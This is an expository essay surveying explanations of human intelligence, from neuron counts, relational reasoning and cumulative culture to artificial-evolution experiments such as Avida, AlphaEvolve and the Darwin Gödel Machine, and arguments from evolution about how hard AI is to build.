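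These counts are less certain than the table suggests. Goriely argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024) that the human total could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. Whale estimates vary more. In 2014, researchers counted cells in thin slices of pilot whale cortex, scaled up the result, and estimated 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice the human number. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* reports that the slice method had given 12.8 billion for the minke whale, four times the count from dissolved tissue. If the pilot whale estimate is too high by the same factor, the true number is about 9 billion, and humans still have more. If it is correct, the number of cortical neurons cannot by itself explain human intelligence.

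Researchers also disagree about whether the human brain kept the proportions of an ape's. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites figures showing that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. The study reported in Neuroscience News counted neurons instead, and found that the prefrontal region contains about the same share of cortical neurons in humans as in other primates. The findings differ partly because researchers draw the region's boundary in different places.

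### What extra capacity could do

The number of neurons in a brain does not explain how having more of them makes algebra possible. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) propose an explanation in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*. They define information capacity as how much information a brain can store and pass between its systems in a given time. They argue that genetic changes increased this capacity throughout the human brain, and that abilities such as language and complex tool use followed without a special mechanism for each.

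Their main evidence is that humans do better even on tasks that have nothing to do with language or social life. In one such task, an animal sees three wooden objects and gets food if it tips over the odd one out.

| Learners | Average trials to reach 90% correct |
|---|---|
| Children aged six | 96 |
| Children aged three to five | 203 |
| Chimpanzees | 2,208 |
| Monkeys | 3,508 |

Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800 trials.

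A small increase in capacity could produce a new kind of ability because a learner with too little memory cannot detect some patterns. Someone who can hold only three items in memory sees ABA and has no reason to suspect that AB is repeating, but a fourth item, in ABAB, reveals the repetition. Cantlon and Piantadosi tested this with a program that looked for the shortest rule for generating a sequence. For sequences of fewer than four or five items, the rule was generally no shorter than the sequence itself, so even an ideal learner could only memorise them. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also has four terms.

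They also cite a theorem that a computer whose memory grows too slowly with the length of its input can recognise only simple patterns. It cannot check, for instance, that a string has as many *b*s as *a*s. But the theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, and every real brain has a fixed limit on its memory. The theorem therefore illustrates how memory can matter, but doesn't show that apes and humans fall on opposite sides of this threshold.

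The odd-one-out results also fit a smooth increase less well than Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest. Rhesus monkeys have about 1.7 billion cortical neurons. Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many but learned only 1.6 times as fast. Humans have about 2.5 times as many as chimpanzees, and the younger children learned 11 times as fast. Either capacity rises much more steeply than neuron number between chimpanzees and humans, or the children had another advantage. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute part of the children's lead to instruction, which involves language and culture. They also acknowledge that capacity is hard to measure directly. Until researchers can do so, they risk inferring low capacity from the same failures it is meant to explain.

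### Changes of architecture

Werbos and Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, propose four levels of brain architecture, which they call rodent, primate, human and cetacean (whales and dolphins). They reject the idea that any lineage became more intelligent just by adding more of what it already had. At the primate level, they emphasise mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it sees another do the same. They think these neurons allow learning by observation.

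Werbos and Wack base their case for a separate human level on ion channels, the pores through which charged particles enter and leave a nerve cell. In nine of the ten mammal species that Lou Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues studied in 2021, a given volume of cortex had the same channel capacity regardless of cell size. Humans, the tenth species, had far fewer channels in their neurons than this pattern predicts. Werbos and Wack suggest that the energy saved allowed more long-distance wiring between brain areas.

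This is a real difference between human and monkey neurons, but the ten species included no apes. The change may have happened before the human and chimpanzee lineages split, and if so, it cannot explain the difference between them. Wiring and size are also not always separate explanations. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* compared 14 primate species and found that larger brains have sparser long-distance connections, so growth alone alters the architecture. Werbos and Wack decline to rank species by cognition, which they regard as a cultural layer on top of the brain. They point out that average IQ scores rose by about 30 points in the twentieth century, while the brain did not change biologically. Even if they are right about architecture, much of the gap in what apes and humans can do would still need a cultural explanation.

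### Reasoning about relations

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) offer a psychological version of the new-mechanism explanation in *Darwin's mistake*. They accept that other animals perceive relations, such as one object being larger than another, but argue that only humans reason about relations between relations. A young child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse. To see this, the child has to separate a role, such as "the one who lives there", from whoever fills it. Telling "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John" requires the same separation.

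Several animals seem to pass tests of this ability. Shown the pair AA, they choose BB over CD, apparently because BB, like AA, is a pair of identical items. Penn and colleagues answer that an animal could succeed by judging how varied each display looks. Information theory measures variety in bits, with 16 identical pictures scoring 0, 16 different ones 4, and two different ones only 1. An animal that relies on variety should have trouble recognising "different" when there are only two pictures. Joël Fagot and colleagues had found this in baboons in 2001. When they cut the displays from 16 pictures to two, the baboons fell to chance on "different" trials but not on "same" trials, while people did as well as before.

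The best evidence for true analogy came from one chimpanzee, Sarah, who in 1981 reportedly judged that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. Nobody had repeated the result when researchers retested her on analogies between shapes. They found that she was counting how many features changed, so she treated a change of colour and shape as the same as a change of size and shading.

Bownds (2008) reports in *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?* that most of the commentaries published with the paper opposed it, and that several cited dolphins and birds. R. Allen Gardner complained that nearly all the comparisons between children and chimpanzees allowed the tester to give the subject cues. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, argued that animals might reason about relations better if they first had the experiences that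 prepare children to do so. In 2015 he and Russian colleagues reported an encouraging case in which hooded crows that had learned to match identical items went on to match pairs by relation without further training, even when each display had only two items.

The crows weaken the claim that animals respond only to large differences in variety. But the relations were visible, such as having the same colour or size, so we still don't know whether a crow could connect padlocks with tin cans. The strict form of the thesis is also hard to confirm, because an animal may fail a test for many reasons besides lacking the ability.

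### Whether language made the difference

Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky argue that language was the decisive change. They propose that a single mutation let one human ancestor combine two elements into a unit and then combine that unit with others. For example, "ate" and "marshmallows" form a phrase, which then joins with "Wendy". In their account, this ability first improved thought and was only later used for speech.

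Penn and colleagues think that reasoning about relations would have helped an ape that used tools and had scheming rivals, even if it could not talk. Gentner and Christie (2008) reply that language and relational reasoning strengthen each other, because learning a language takes analogy and words make relations easier to think about. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe evidence that supports this. Children under four match relations only if they have a word for them, such as "same", and chimpanzees match them better after learning a plastic token with that meaning.

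Adults, however, can reason without working grammar. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with brain damage who could no longer tell "the lion killed the man" from "the man killed the lion", but could still tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and solve both. All three had learned arithmetic while their language was intact, so the study does not show that people can learn such skills without language. Werbos and Wack mention Ildefonso, a deaf man who learned his first language in his late twenties. He could already plan, but reportedly gained abstract reasoning along with language. This single case is weak evidence.

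Apes' difficulty with language seems to come partly from limited memory. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a child and a young bonobo who had similar experience of spoken words and symbols. Over nine months, the average length of the child's utterances grew from 1.9 to 3.2 meaningful units, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo could tell "put some water in the Coke" from "put some Coke in the water", so it used word order. But it struggled with "give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which has the same kind of grammar but more to remember.

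### The same tests for apes and children

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included following a reward as it moved under cups, comparing quantities and choosing a tool that would work. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and copying a solution an adult had demonstrated.

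| | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | about 36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | about 33% |

If humans were more intelligent in every way, the children should have led on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, and that these skills later help children to surpass apes in everything else. Discover's *the long journey to complex thought* summarises an explanation of where such skills came from by Michael Tomasello, one of the team. In Tomasello's account, human ancestors first began to forage together and to point things out to each other, and later adapted to life in larger groups.

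The comparison was somewhat uneven. The apes had to learn from humans rather than their own species, and the children had a parent in the room. The children were also very young. Victoria Wobber and colleagues reported in 2014 that apes and children performed alike on physical tasks at age two, but that by four the children had moved ahead while the apes had hardly improved. Social learning would produce this pattern, but so would a brain with more capacity that takes longer to mature.

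Cantlon and Piantadosi think that social learning itself requires more capacity, because the learner has to keep up with someone else's pace. In one experiment, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys copied the first one or two stages of a puzzle-box solution, but only the children went on to the third. On their view, the apes and monkeys failed because the sequence was too long for them, not because children have a special talent for copying.

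### Knowledge that nobody worked out

Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) reports the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that human brilliance comes more from sharing information in communities and across generations than from the power of people's brains. Through this process, called cumulative culture, knowledge and technique can improve because each generation starts from what the last one knew.

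One of his examples is bitter manioc, a root that contains compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the root, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so a cook who skipped the other steps would save hours of work and notice nothing wrong until signs of poisoning appeared years later. An animal that learned from reward, or a clever person who tested each step, would drop the steps that prevent this slow poisoning. People are safe because they copy the whole procedure without knowing why it works.

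Intelligence without local knowledge can be of little use. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in Australia. They ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate, but they prepared it differently and grew weaker even though they felt full. Both died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

### When copying helps

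The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1988 that copying does not automatically make a population better off. Suppose the right behaviour is worth 10 units, and an individual can always discover it by trial and error, which uses up 4 units and leaves 6. A copier avoids this loss by imitating a random member of the previous generation. But in one generation out of five, the environment changes and all the old behaviour becomes wrong.

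If *p* is the share of copiers and *q* the average share of the population that behaves correctly, then

*q* = (1 − *p*) + 0.8*pq*

because everyone who learns alone is right, while a copier is right only if the environment has stayed the same and the person copied was right. A copier's average return is 10 × 0.8 × *q*.

| Share of copiers | Average return to a copier | Return to learning alone |
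|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 8.0 | 6 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 6 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 6 |
| 62.5% | 6.0 | 6 |
| 80% | 4.4 | 6 |

Copiers spread until they make up 62.5% of the population. Everyone then has an average fitness of 6, the same as if nobody copied, because copiers use information without producing any. This is called Rogers' paradox because humans copy often and owe their success to culture, yet copying in the model doesn't make the population fitter.

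The paradox disappears if individuals copy first and learn for themselves only when the copied behaviour fails. Each then gets 10 in four generations out of five and 6 in the fifth, an average of 9.2. But they must be able to recognise failure, which manioc eaters could not do for years. The paradox also disappears if people can improve on what they copy. Suppose each generation retains a share *f* of what the last one knew and adds 10 techniques. The total levels off at 10/(1 − *f*), which is 20 techniques if each generation retains half, 100 if it retains 90% and 1,000 if it retains 99%. A species that copies slightly more faithfully can therefore end up with far more knowledge.

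Muthukrishna and colleagues built a simulation to find out when culture would enlarge brains. Their simulated individuals inherit a brain size, which limits how much useful knowledge they can hold, and a tendency to learn alone or from others. Larger brains raise the risk of death, while knowledge lowers it. Groups with more knowledge can support more members, which gives each member more people to learn from. In most conditions, brain size and knowledge both settled at modest levels. They drove each other upwards only in a narrow range of conditions, where copying was accurate, the environment rewarded knowledge, individuals already learned well by themselves, and most offspring did not come from just a few individuals.

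The simulation suggests why this happened in only one lineage. It also reproduces correlations between brain size and group size among primates, but later research has not supported those correlations well. Because the simulation assumes that larger brains hold more culture, it cannot be used to test whether human brains grew for that reason.

### Thinking skills as inventions

In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes takes the cultural explanation further, arguing that people inherit some of their mental processes through culture, as well as knowledge. She compares these processes to reading, a learned skill that changes the brain. She thinks children also develop imitation, language and the ability to understand other minds through ordinary learning, with help from adults.

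Studies of infants and deaf people offer some support for the idea that humans learn to imitate and to reason about other people's beliefs. In 2016, Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues followed 106 babies through their first nine weeks and found no reliable evidence that they imitated any of 11 gestures, although earlier studies had suggested that newborns copy facial expressions. In Nicaragua, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas studied deaf adults who had grown up with an early form of a new sign language that had few signs for thinking and knowing. These adults were poor at predicting what a person with a false belief would do, but they improved after learning more of these signs.

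Upbringing alone does not explain the gap. In 1931, Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in an infant chimpanzee, Gua, and raised her for nine months beside their son Donald. Gua learned to respond to many phrases but never learned to speak, while Donald began to imitate her food barks. Heyes accepts that genetic differences give humans more tolerant temperaments, more attention to faces and voices, and more powerful general learning than apes. Her theory therefore depends on some of the extra capacity that Cantlon and Piantadosi describe. It conflicts more directly with the claim that evolution built a special mechanism for language or for understanding minds.

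### Small changes and large jumps

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a few million years of selection and a brain a few times larger took hominins from roughly an ape's abilities to science and engineering. He argues that these gains did not require ever greater amounts of selection, and infers that a modest improvement in an AI's design could also bring a large jump in ability.

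Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, replied in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that evolution was not selecting for technological ability. A chimpanzee slightly better at science or at accumulating culture would not have had more offspring, so selection had left these abilities undeveloped, and they could improve quickly once they mattered. Similarly, a breeder who had always selected dogs for herding might see tracking improve suddenly after starting to select for scent, but one who had selected for scent all along would not. Engineers work on useful abilities from the start, so Christiano expected weaker versions of a powerful AI to appear first and to have large effects themselves. He predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

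A new mechanism would support Yudkowsky most strongly, because adding one component would have transformed everything else, and engineers might find such a component without much warning. But this support depends on the mechanism having appeared almost complete, which Penn and colleagues do not claim. They hold that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps and that animals already have some of its parts.

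The growth of the human brain partly supports both sides. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the brain's size mainly to a few altered regulators of gene activity, which kept it growing at a foetal rate into infancy. If that growth produced language and mathematics, a small change in design led to a large jump in ability. But tripling the brain's size was also a large increase in resources, and it took millions of years. Anyone who had measured capacity during that time might have predicted the change, as Christiano would expect.

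The cultural explanation mostly supports Christiano. The steepest rise was in accumulated knowledge, not in what one brain could do alone, and a machine trained on human writing starts with much of that knowledge. But the formula for retained knowledge also partly supports Yudkowsky, since raising retention from 90% to 99% multiplies a population's knowledge by ten. Christiano's premise also fits chimpanzees better than later hominins. In the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, selection favours learning from others long before anyone has advanced technology.

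Hominins made hand axes to much the same design for over a million years while their brains grew by around half, so technology did not improve sharply as soon as brains grew. Knowledge may have needed a long time to accumulate, or a new mental mechanism may have appeared late. We cannot tell which from stone tools alone.

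## Growing intelligence by selection in computers

Biologists cannot rerun the history of life to see whether minds would evolve again, but a programmer can run a simulated history a thousand times and change one condition at a time. Some researchers have used these simulations to study how replicators, complex abilities or arms races begin. Others hope that simulated evolution will produce artificial general intelligence.

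### Replicators from random code

In 1991, the biologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a simulated world in which self-copying programs competed for memory and processing time. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that the programs diversified and that some became parasites on others. But Ray had written the first replicator himself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tried to get replicators to emerge without writing one.

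They used a programming language with only ten instructions. These move two pointers along a string of bytes, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and repeat a loop. Most of the 256 possible byte values do nothing. The simulation runs as follows:

1. The computer fills 131,072 strings, each 64 bytes long, with random values.
2. It picks two strings at random, joins them and runs the result as a program. Instructions and data share the same string, so the program can overwrite itself and its partner.
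3. It stops after at most 8,192 steps, cuts the string in two and returns both halves to the population.
4. It does the same with the other strings and changes about 0.024% of bytes at random. This completes one epoch.

The procedure does not score the programs, but in 40% of 1,000 runs, programs that copied themselves over their partners took over the population within 16,000 epochs. Compressing the whole population revealed the takeover, because copies compress much better than random bytes.

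Few of these takeovers could have come from replicators present at the start. Only three of 1,000 runs had a takeover in the first 128 epochs, whereas a single hand-written replicator took over in 22% of runs of that length. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation as with it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and each other.

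Once replicators exist, they can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. In a version based on the Z80, a real processor, early replicators copied themselves a few bytes at a time. They were later replaced by others that used the processor's instruction for copying whole blocks of memory. The programs became better at copying, but they had little to gain from any other ability. With SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, no replicators appeared even after billions of executions. The shortest one the researchers could write by hand took 60 bytes, which may be too long to arise by chance.

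Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), from the same Google group, later questioned how much the interactions had contributed. In *BFF*, they built a detector that recognises a replicator before it spreads, and compared several ways of finding the first replicator.

| Source of new programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs that run in pairs and rewrite each other | 5 million |
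| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the two pointers 64 bytes apart, ready to copy one string onto the next. Interaction was about six times as fast as unadjusted random sampling, but much slower than sampling with better odds. The odds also made a large difference when the researchers changed only about one byte in 200 at each step. That search took 950 million programs with all values equally likely and 1.9 million with the best odds. Someone who knew something about replicators chose the better odds, so the result does not show that unguided mutation is an efficient search.

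### Prediction and merger

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who leads the Google group, developed a much wider theory in his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). According to a summary by Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, he holds that intelligence is prediction, regardless of the material, and that it is continuous from the first self-replicating molecules to modern AI. He therefore considers language models genuinely intelligent. He also told the Harvard Gazette, in *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), that brains are literally computers.

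His explanation of how minds grew draws on the biologist Lynn Margulis's theory of symbiogenesis, in which separate organisms combine into a new one. For example, mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that came to live inside other cells. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *What Is Intelligence?*, he argues that symbiotic partners must model each other and that they can compute in parallel when they merge. Merging would thus favor better prediction and add computing capacity for it.

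Even if this is right, natural selection may still be the main explanation of evolution. A merger produces a new kind of organism, but selection still affects whether it spreads. An essay in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) suggests that selection may lose its primacy and presents Dawkins as Margulis's opponent, but he accepted her account of mitochondria.

A stronger challenge comes from Knierim and colleagues, including Agüera y Arcas. They defined a merger as a copying step that brings together bytes not previously copied together, and cancelled interactions that built up too many layers of mergers. Replicators still appeared, though somewhat later when the limit was strict, but they did not take over. So in this system, mergers mattered for the spread of replicators but not for their origin. The group still thinks recombining genes is important in biology, but no longer considers these interactions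 an effective model of it.

The claim about prediction is so broad that it explains little about brains. A loop that copies 64 bytes has no senses and no model of its surroundings, so calling it predictive doesn't help explain how animals came to plan. Critics of related theories in neuroscience also raise the "dark-room problem", which is that an animal that wanted only to predict accurately could stay in a dark, silent room where nothing surprising happened. Defenders reply that animals expect to be fed, so hunger would be a surprise. But this expectation functions as a goal, and we still need selection to explain where it came from.

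### Complex functions in Avida

Replicators that only copy themselves need selection pressure to become more capable. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) created this pressure in Avida, a simulated world where programs compete for processing time. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a hand-written program that could only copy itself. Random errors changed about one offspring in five.

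A program ran faster, and therefore reproduced faster, if it performed any of nine logic functions. The easiest functions doubled its speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. For example, if the strings were only four bits long, 1100 and 1010 would give 1001. An output with even one wrong bit did not increase the program's speed. To perform EQU, a program had to use NAND, the only logic operation among its instructions, at least five times.

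The researchers ran the populations for nearly 16,000 generations, measured by the ancestor's breeding time, and varied which functions earned a reward.

| Rewarded functions | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row tried an average of 21.5 million programs, more than the 12.2 million in the first row. They failed because a program that had part of EQU gained nothing from it, so selection did not preserve the parts. Hinton and Nowlan's problem presents the same difficulty when there is no learning. No particular simpler function was essential, though. EQU evolved at least once under each of 36 schemes that left out one or two rewards.

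Lenski and colleagues traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. The first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions for it, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. Some mutations along the way were harmful. The one just before EQU appeared disabled a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half, but when the researchers reversed it, the program could no longer perform EQU.

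The experiment might be criticised as arranged to succeed, but Lenski and colleagues answer that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. This is a good defence of the claim that selection can build complex functions, but it doesn't show that natural environments provide suitable steps towards any given ability. In Avida the researchers chose which functions to reward, and once a population could perform all nine, there were no further rewards for new functions.

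### Bodies that make learning easier

Avida's programs did not learn during their lives. *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* (Gupta, Savarese and colleagues, 2021) combined an outer loop of selection with an inner loop of reinforcement learning. The simulated animals had a ball for a head and up to ten limbs. A population began with 576 random bodies, each controlled by a neural network with random weights. Each network had 5 million interactions with its surroundings to learn to move, and its average reward at the end was the body's fitness.

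The computer then repeatedly picked four animals and let the fittest produce a child with a slightly altered body. The child inherited no learned skills and started with a new random network. Some populations lived on flat ground, some on ground with hills, steps and rubble, and some had to push a box across such ground.

Within ten generations, the best animals took half as long to reach a set level of performance. In one lineage, an eighth-generation animal matched its first-generation ancestor's end-of-life performance with a fifth of the training. The evolved bodies were steadier and used less energy, which made them easier for a network to control. Animals from the box-pushing populations also outperformed those from flat ground on seven of eight new tasks, with the networks learning each task from scratch.

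Gupta and colleagues call this a Baldwin effect, which Kriegman and colleagues had already shown in simulated soft robots. It stops short of the full effect described earlier, because no animal was born able to walk. Gupta's team did not select directly for fast learning, but they gave every animal the same amount of practice, so fast learners would tend to score higher at the end, as in Midler and Vazquez's experiment.

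Work with other evolving robots supports the idea that bodies matter for learning. In *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems*, robots that both evolved and learned took eight generations to reach a speed that robots without learning reached in 21, although the learning robots needed many more trials in total. In *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles*, the benefit of learning grew more slowly when researchers replaced each inherited body with a random one. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, however, only bodies evolved. People had designed the learning method, and no new kind of mind could appear.

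### An arms race at hide-and-seek

Humphrey's theory that clever rivals favour cleverer descendants suggests another way to keep abilities growing. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, placed two teams of simulated agents in an area with boxes, ramps and walls. At each moment, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers received the opposite. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move. The agents learned to use the objects, although nobody rewarded them for doing so.

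| Games played, roughly | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Early training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps far away before the seekers can move |
| 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
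| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Agents could ride a box because the simulator let them push themselves along while holding the box beneath them. Each successful strategy gave the other team a new problem, so the researchers did not have to design harder tasks. All the agents shared a network that improved through reinforcement learning rather than natural selection, so the experiment shows an arms race in the inner loop.

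The agents' skills were also narrow. Training at hide-and-seek helped them on three of five tests that used the same kinds of object. On one of the other two, which involved building a shelter around a cylinder, the trained agents learned slightly more slowly than beginners, although they had built many shelters in hide-and-seek. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the possible strategies in their environment are limited and would probably not go beyond these six stages.

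### Programmes for general intelligence

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist, proposed in 2019 that researchers should combine such processes in what he called AI-generating algorithms. Researchers usually try to discover the components of intelligence one at a time and then work out how to combine them, which Clune thought might be very difficult. He proposed automating three things instead: the search for network designs, the search for learning methods, and the creation of environments to learn in. He argued that learned solutions had often replaced hand-designed ones in machine learning, and that evolution on earth showed such a process could produce general intelligence.

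POET, a program that Clune developed with Rui Wang, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, tested the third part. It trained simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses while altering the courses. It kept new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard, and moved walkers to different courses when they did better there than the walkers already on them. Some walkers mastered courses that the same learning method could not solve when applied to them directly. But POET could vary only a few features, such as gaps, stumps and rough ground, so its courses could not keep requiring new kinds of ability.

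David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed more broadly in *Reward is enough* (2021) that an agent that learns to maximise reward in a rich enough environment could acquire perception, language, social skills and even general intelligence as means to that end. For instance, a squirrel that seeks only to avoid hunger benefits from recognising nuts, remembering where it buried them and dealing with other squirrels. They view reproductive success as one possible reward, and do not promise that learning will be quick.

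Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that a single number is a poor way to guide an agent with several needs. An animal that tracks hunger and thirst separately can change its priorities when water becomes scarce, without relearning everything. A reward function can combine several needs into one number, but someone or something has to set the weights, and the right weights may change.

David Abel and colleagues, including Precup and Singh, had identified a more technical limit in 2021. Standard theory assumes that reward depends only on the current situation and action. Suppose a robot may circle a building in either direction but must never turn back. The reward must make both directions equally good at every point, so turning back is equally good too. The problem disappears if the robot's situation includes a memory of its direction, so the designer must choose what the agent can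 represent as well as what it should maximise.

Even if reward is enough in principle, much depends on the environment. Reproductive success has shaped cyanobacteria for billions of years without making them intelligent, and rewarding EQU alone in Avida did not produce EQU. Silver and colleagues can reply that richer environments reward useful intermediate abilities, but then we have to identify those environments to explain intelligence.

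### Search guided by language models

Blind mutation rarely improves a complicated program. If a program has 1,000 characters and each could be any of 100, there are 99,000 ways to change one character, and most of them either break the program or achieve nothing. Replacing a slow method with a better one may require hundreds of changes at once. A language model can propose them all together because it was pretrained on a great deal of code and on explanations of how code works.

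Lehman and colleagues used language models this way in Evolution through Large Models, which *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes as a way to carry programs into new domains. *CodeEvolve* (2025) names FunSearch and Evolution of Heuristics as other pioneers. The best-known later system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes its procedure:

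1. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs automatically.
2. The system shows language models some earlier programs and asks for changes.
3. It runs the new programs and scores them.
4. It adds the best working programs to its collection, while preserving some variety, and repeats from step 2.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls the language models "domain-knowledgeable" mutation operators. Unlike natural mutations, a language model's proposals favour changes that a programmer might expect to work. The same principle applied in Knierim and colleagues' experiment, where making useful bytes more likely sped up the search. The proposals still need testing, because language models often write code that looks plausible but fails.

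AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 that Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling and circuit design among AlphaEvolve's other uses. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the evolving programs were mostly search methods, which then looked for mathematical objects. But the system can work only on problems where a computer can score the answers, and it does not choose those problems. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that AlphaEvolve does not train its language models on the target problem, so better programs accumulate without the models becoming more capable.

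Later systems make better-informed proposals. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) introduces DeepEvolve, which adds research and debugging to the loop. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) uses persistent agents that design and run experiments.

Researchers have also applied the method to AI agents themselves. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are impractical for complex programs, so the *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) relies on tests instead. An agent edits the code that controls how it uses a language model, and the system tests the result on programming tasks. The system keeps an archive of possible parents that includes weaker agents, because their descendants may turn out better than the current best.

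The agents' score on a set of real software repairs rose from 20% to 50%. But the underlying language model did not change, and the agents could not edit the procedure that chose parents and maintained the archive. Successors have changed other parts of the system. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses a measure based on all of an agent's descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

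No experiment has evolved general intelligence from scratch. Experiments that started with random code, simple replicators or untrained networks produced narrow abilities. The language models behind AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine have much broader abilities, but they learned these from human writing before the search began. The lack of success so far is only weak evidence that evolution from scratch cannot work in a computer, since Avida's populations had 3,600 members and Gupta and colleagues' animals evolved for about ten generations. Natural evolution had far more organisms and time, and researchers disagree about how much computation it would take to repeat it.

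## How hard intelligence was for evolution

Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced human intelligence. In the 1970s the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that engineers, who do have foresight, should therefore be able to produce intelligence too. He compared the problem with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers put the argument more formally, reasoning that because evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, people can probably build human-level AI before long.

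### Two forms of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two forms of this argument, which share their first two premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it is not very hard for an evolutionary process.

The argument from problem difficulty adds the claim that a problem manageable for blind evolution will not be extremely difficult for engineers, and that they will solve it before long. This claim does not depend on which methods they use. It amounts to saying that a search through possible programs can find an intelligent one without extraordinary luck, and that practical hardware can run it.

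The argument from evolutionary algorithms includes the further claim that computers will soon be fast enough to carry out, in a few years, as much selection as it took to produce human minds. If the argument is right, artificial evolution has produced only narrow abilities so far because the experiments were far too small.

The first form depends heavily on the inference that engineers can match what evolution did. Selection also produced bodies that heal themselves and grow from a single cell, but engineers cannot yet build anything comparable. Shulman and Bostrom point out that confidence in engineers needs evidence beyond what evolution supplies. Someone who is confident enough that programmers can solve even extremely hard problems doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

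The second premise is less safe than it looks. Evolution did produce intelligence on the one planet we can check, but if it had failed here, we would not exist to check.

### What every observer would see

Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities. In the first, small improvements lead all the way from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. In the second, workable designs are so rare and isolated that only one planet with life in 10^1000 produces human-level intelligence. In either case, the inhabitants of any planet where intelligence evolved would find that evolution had produced their ancestors. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves where observers came to exist. Similarly, we couldn't estimate the odds of winning a lottery by surveying only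 the winners, since all of them bought winning tickets.

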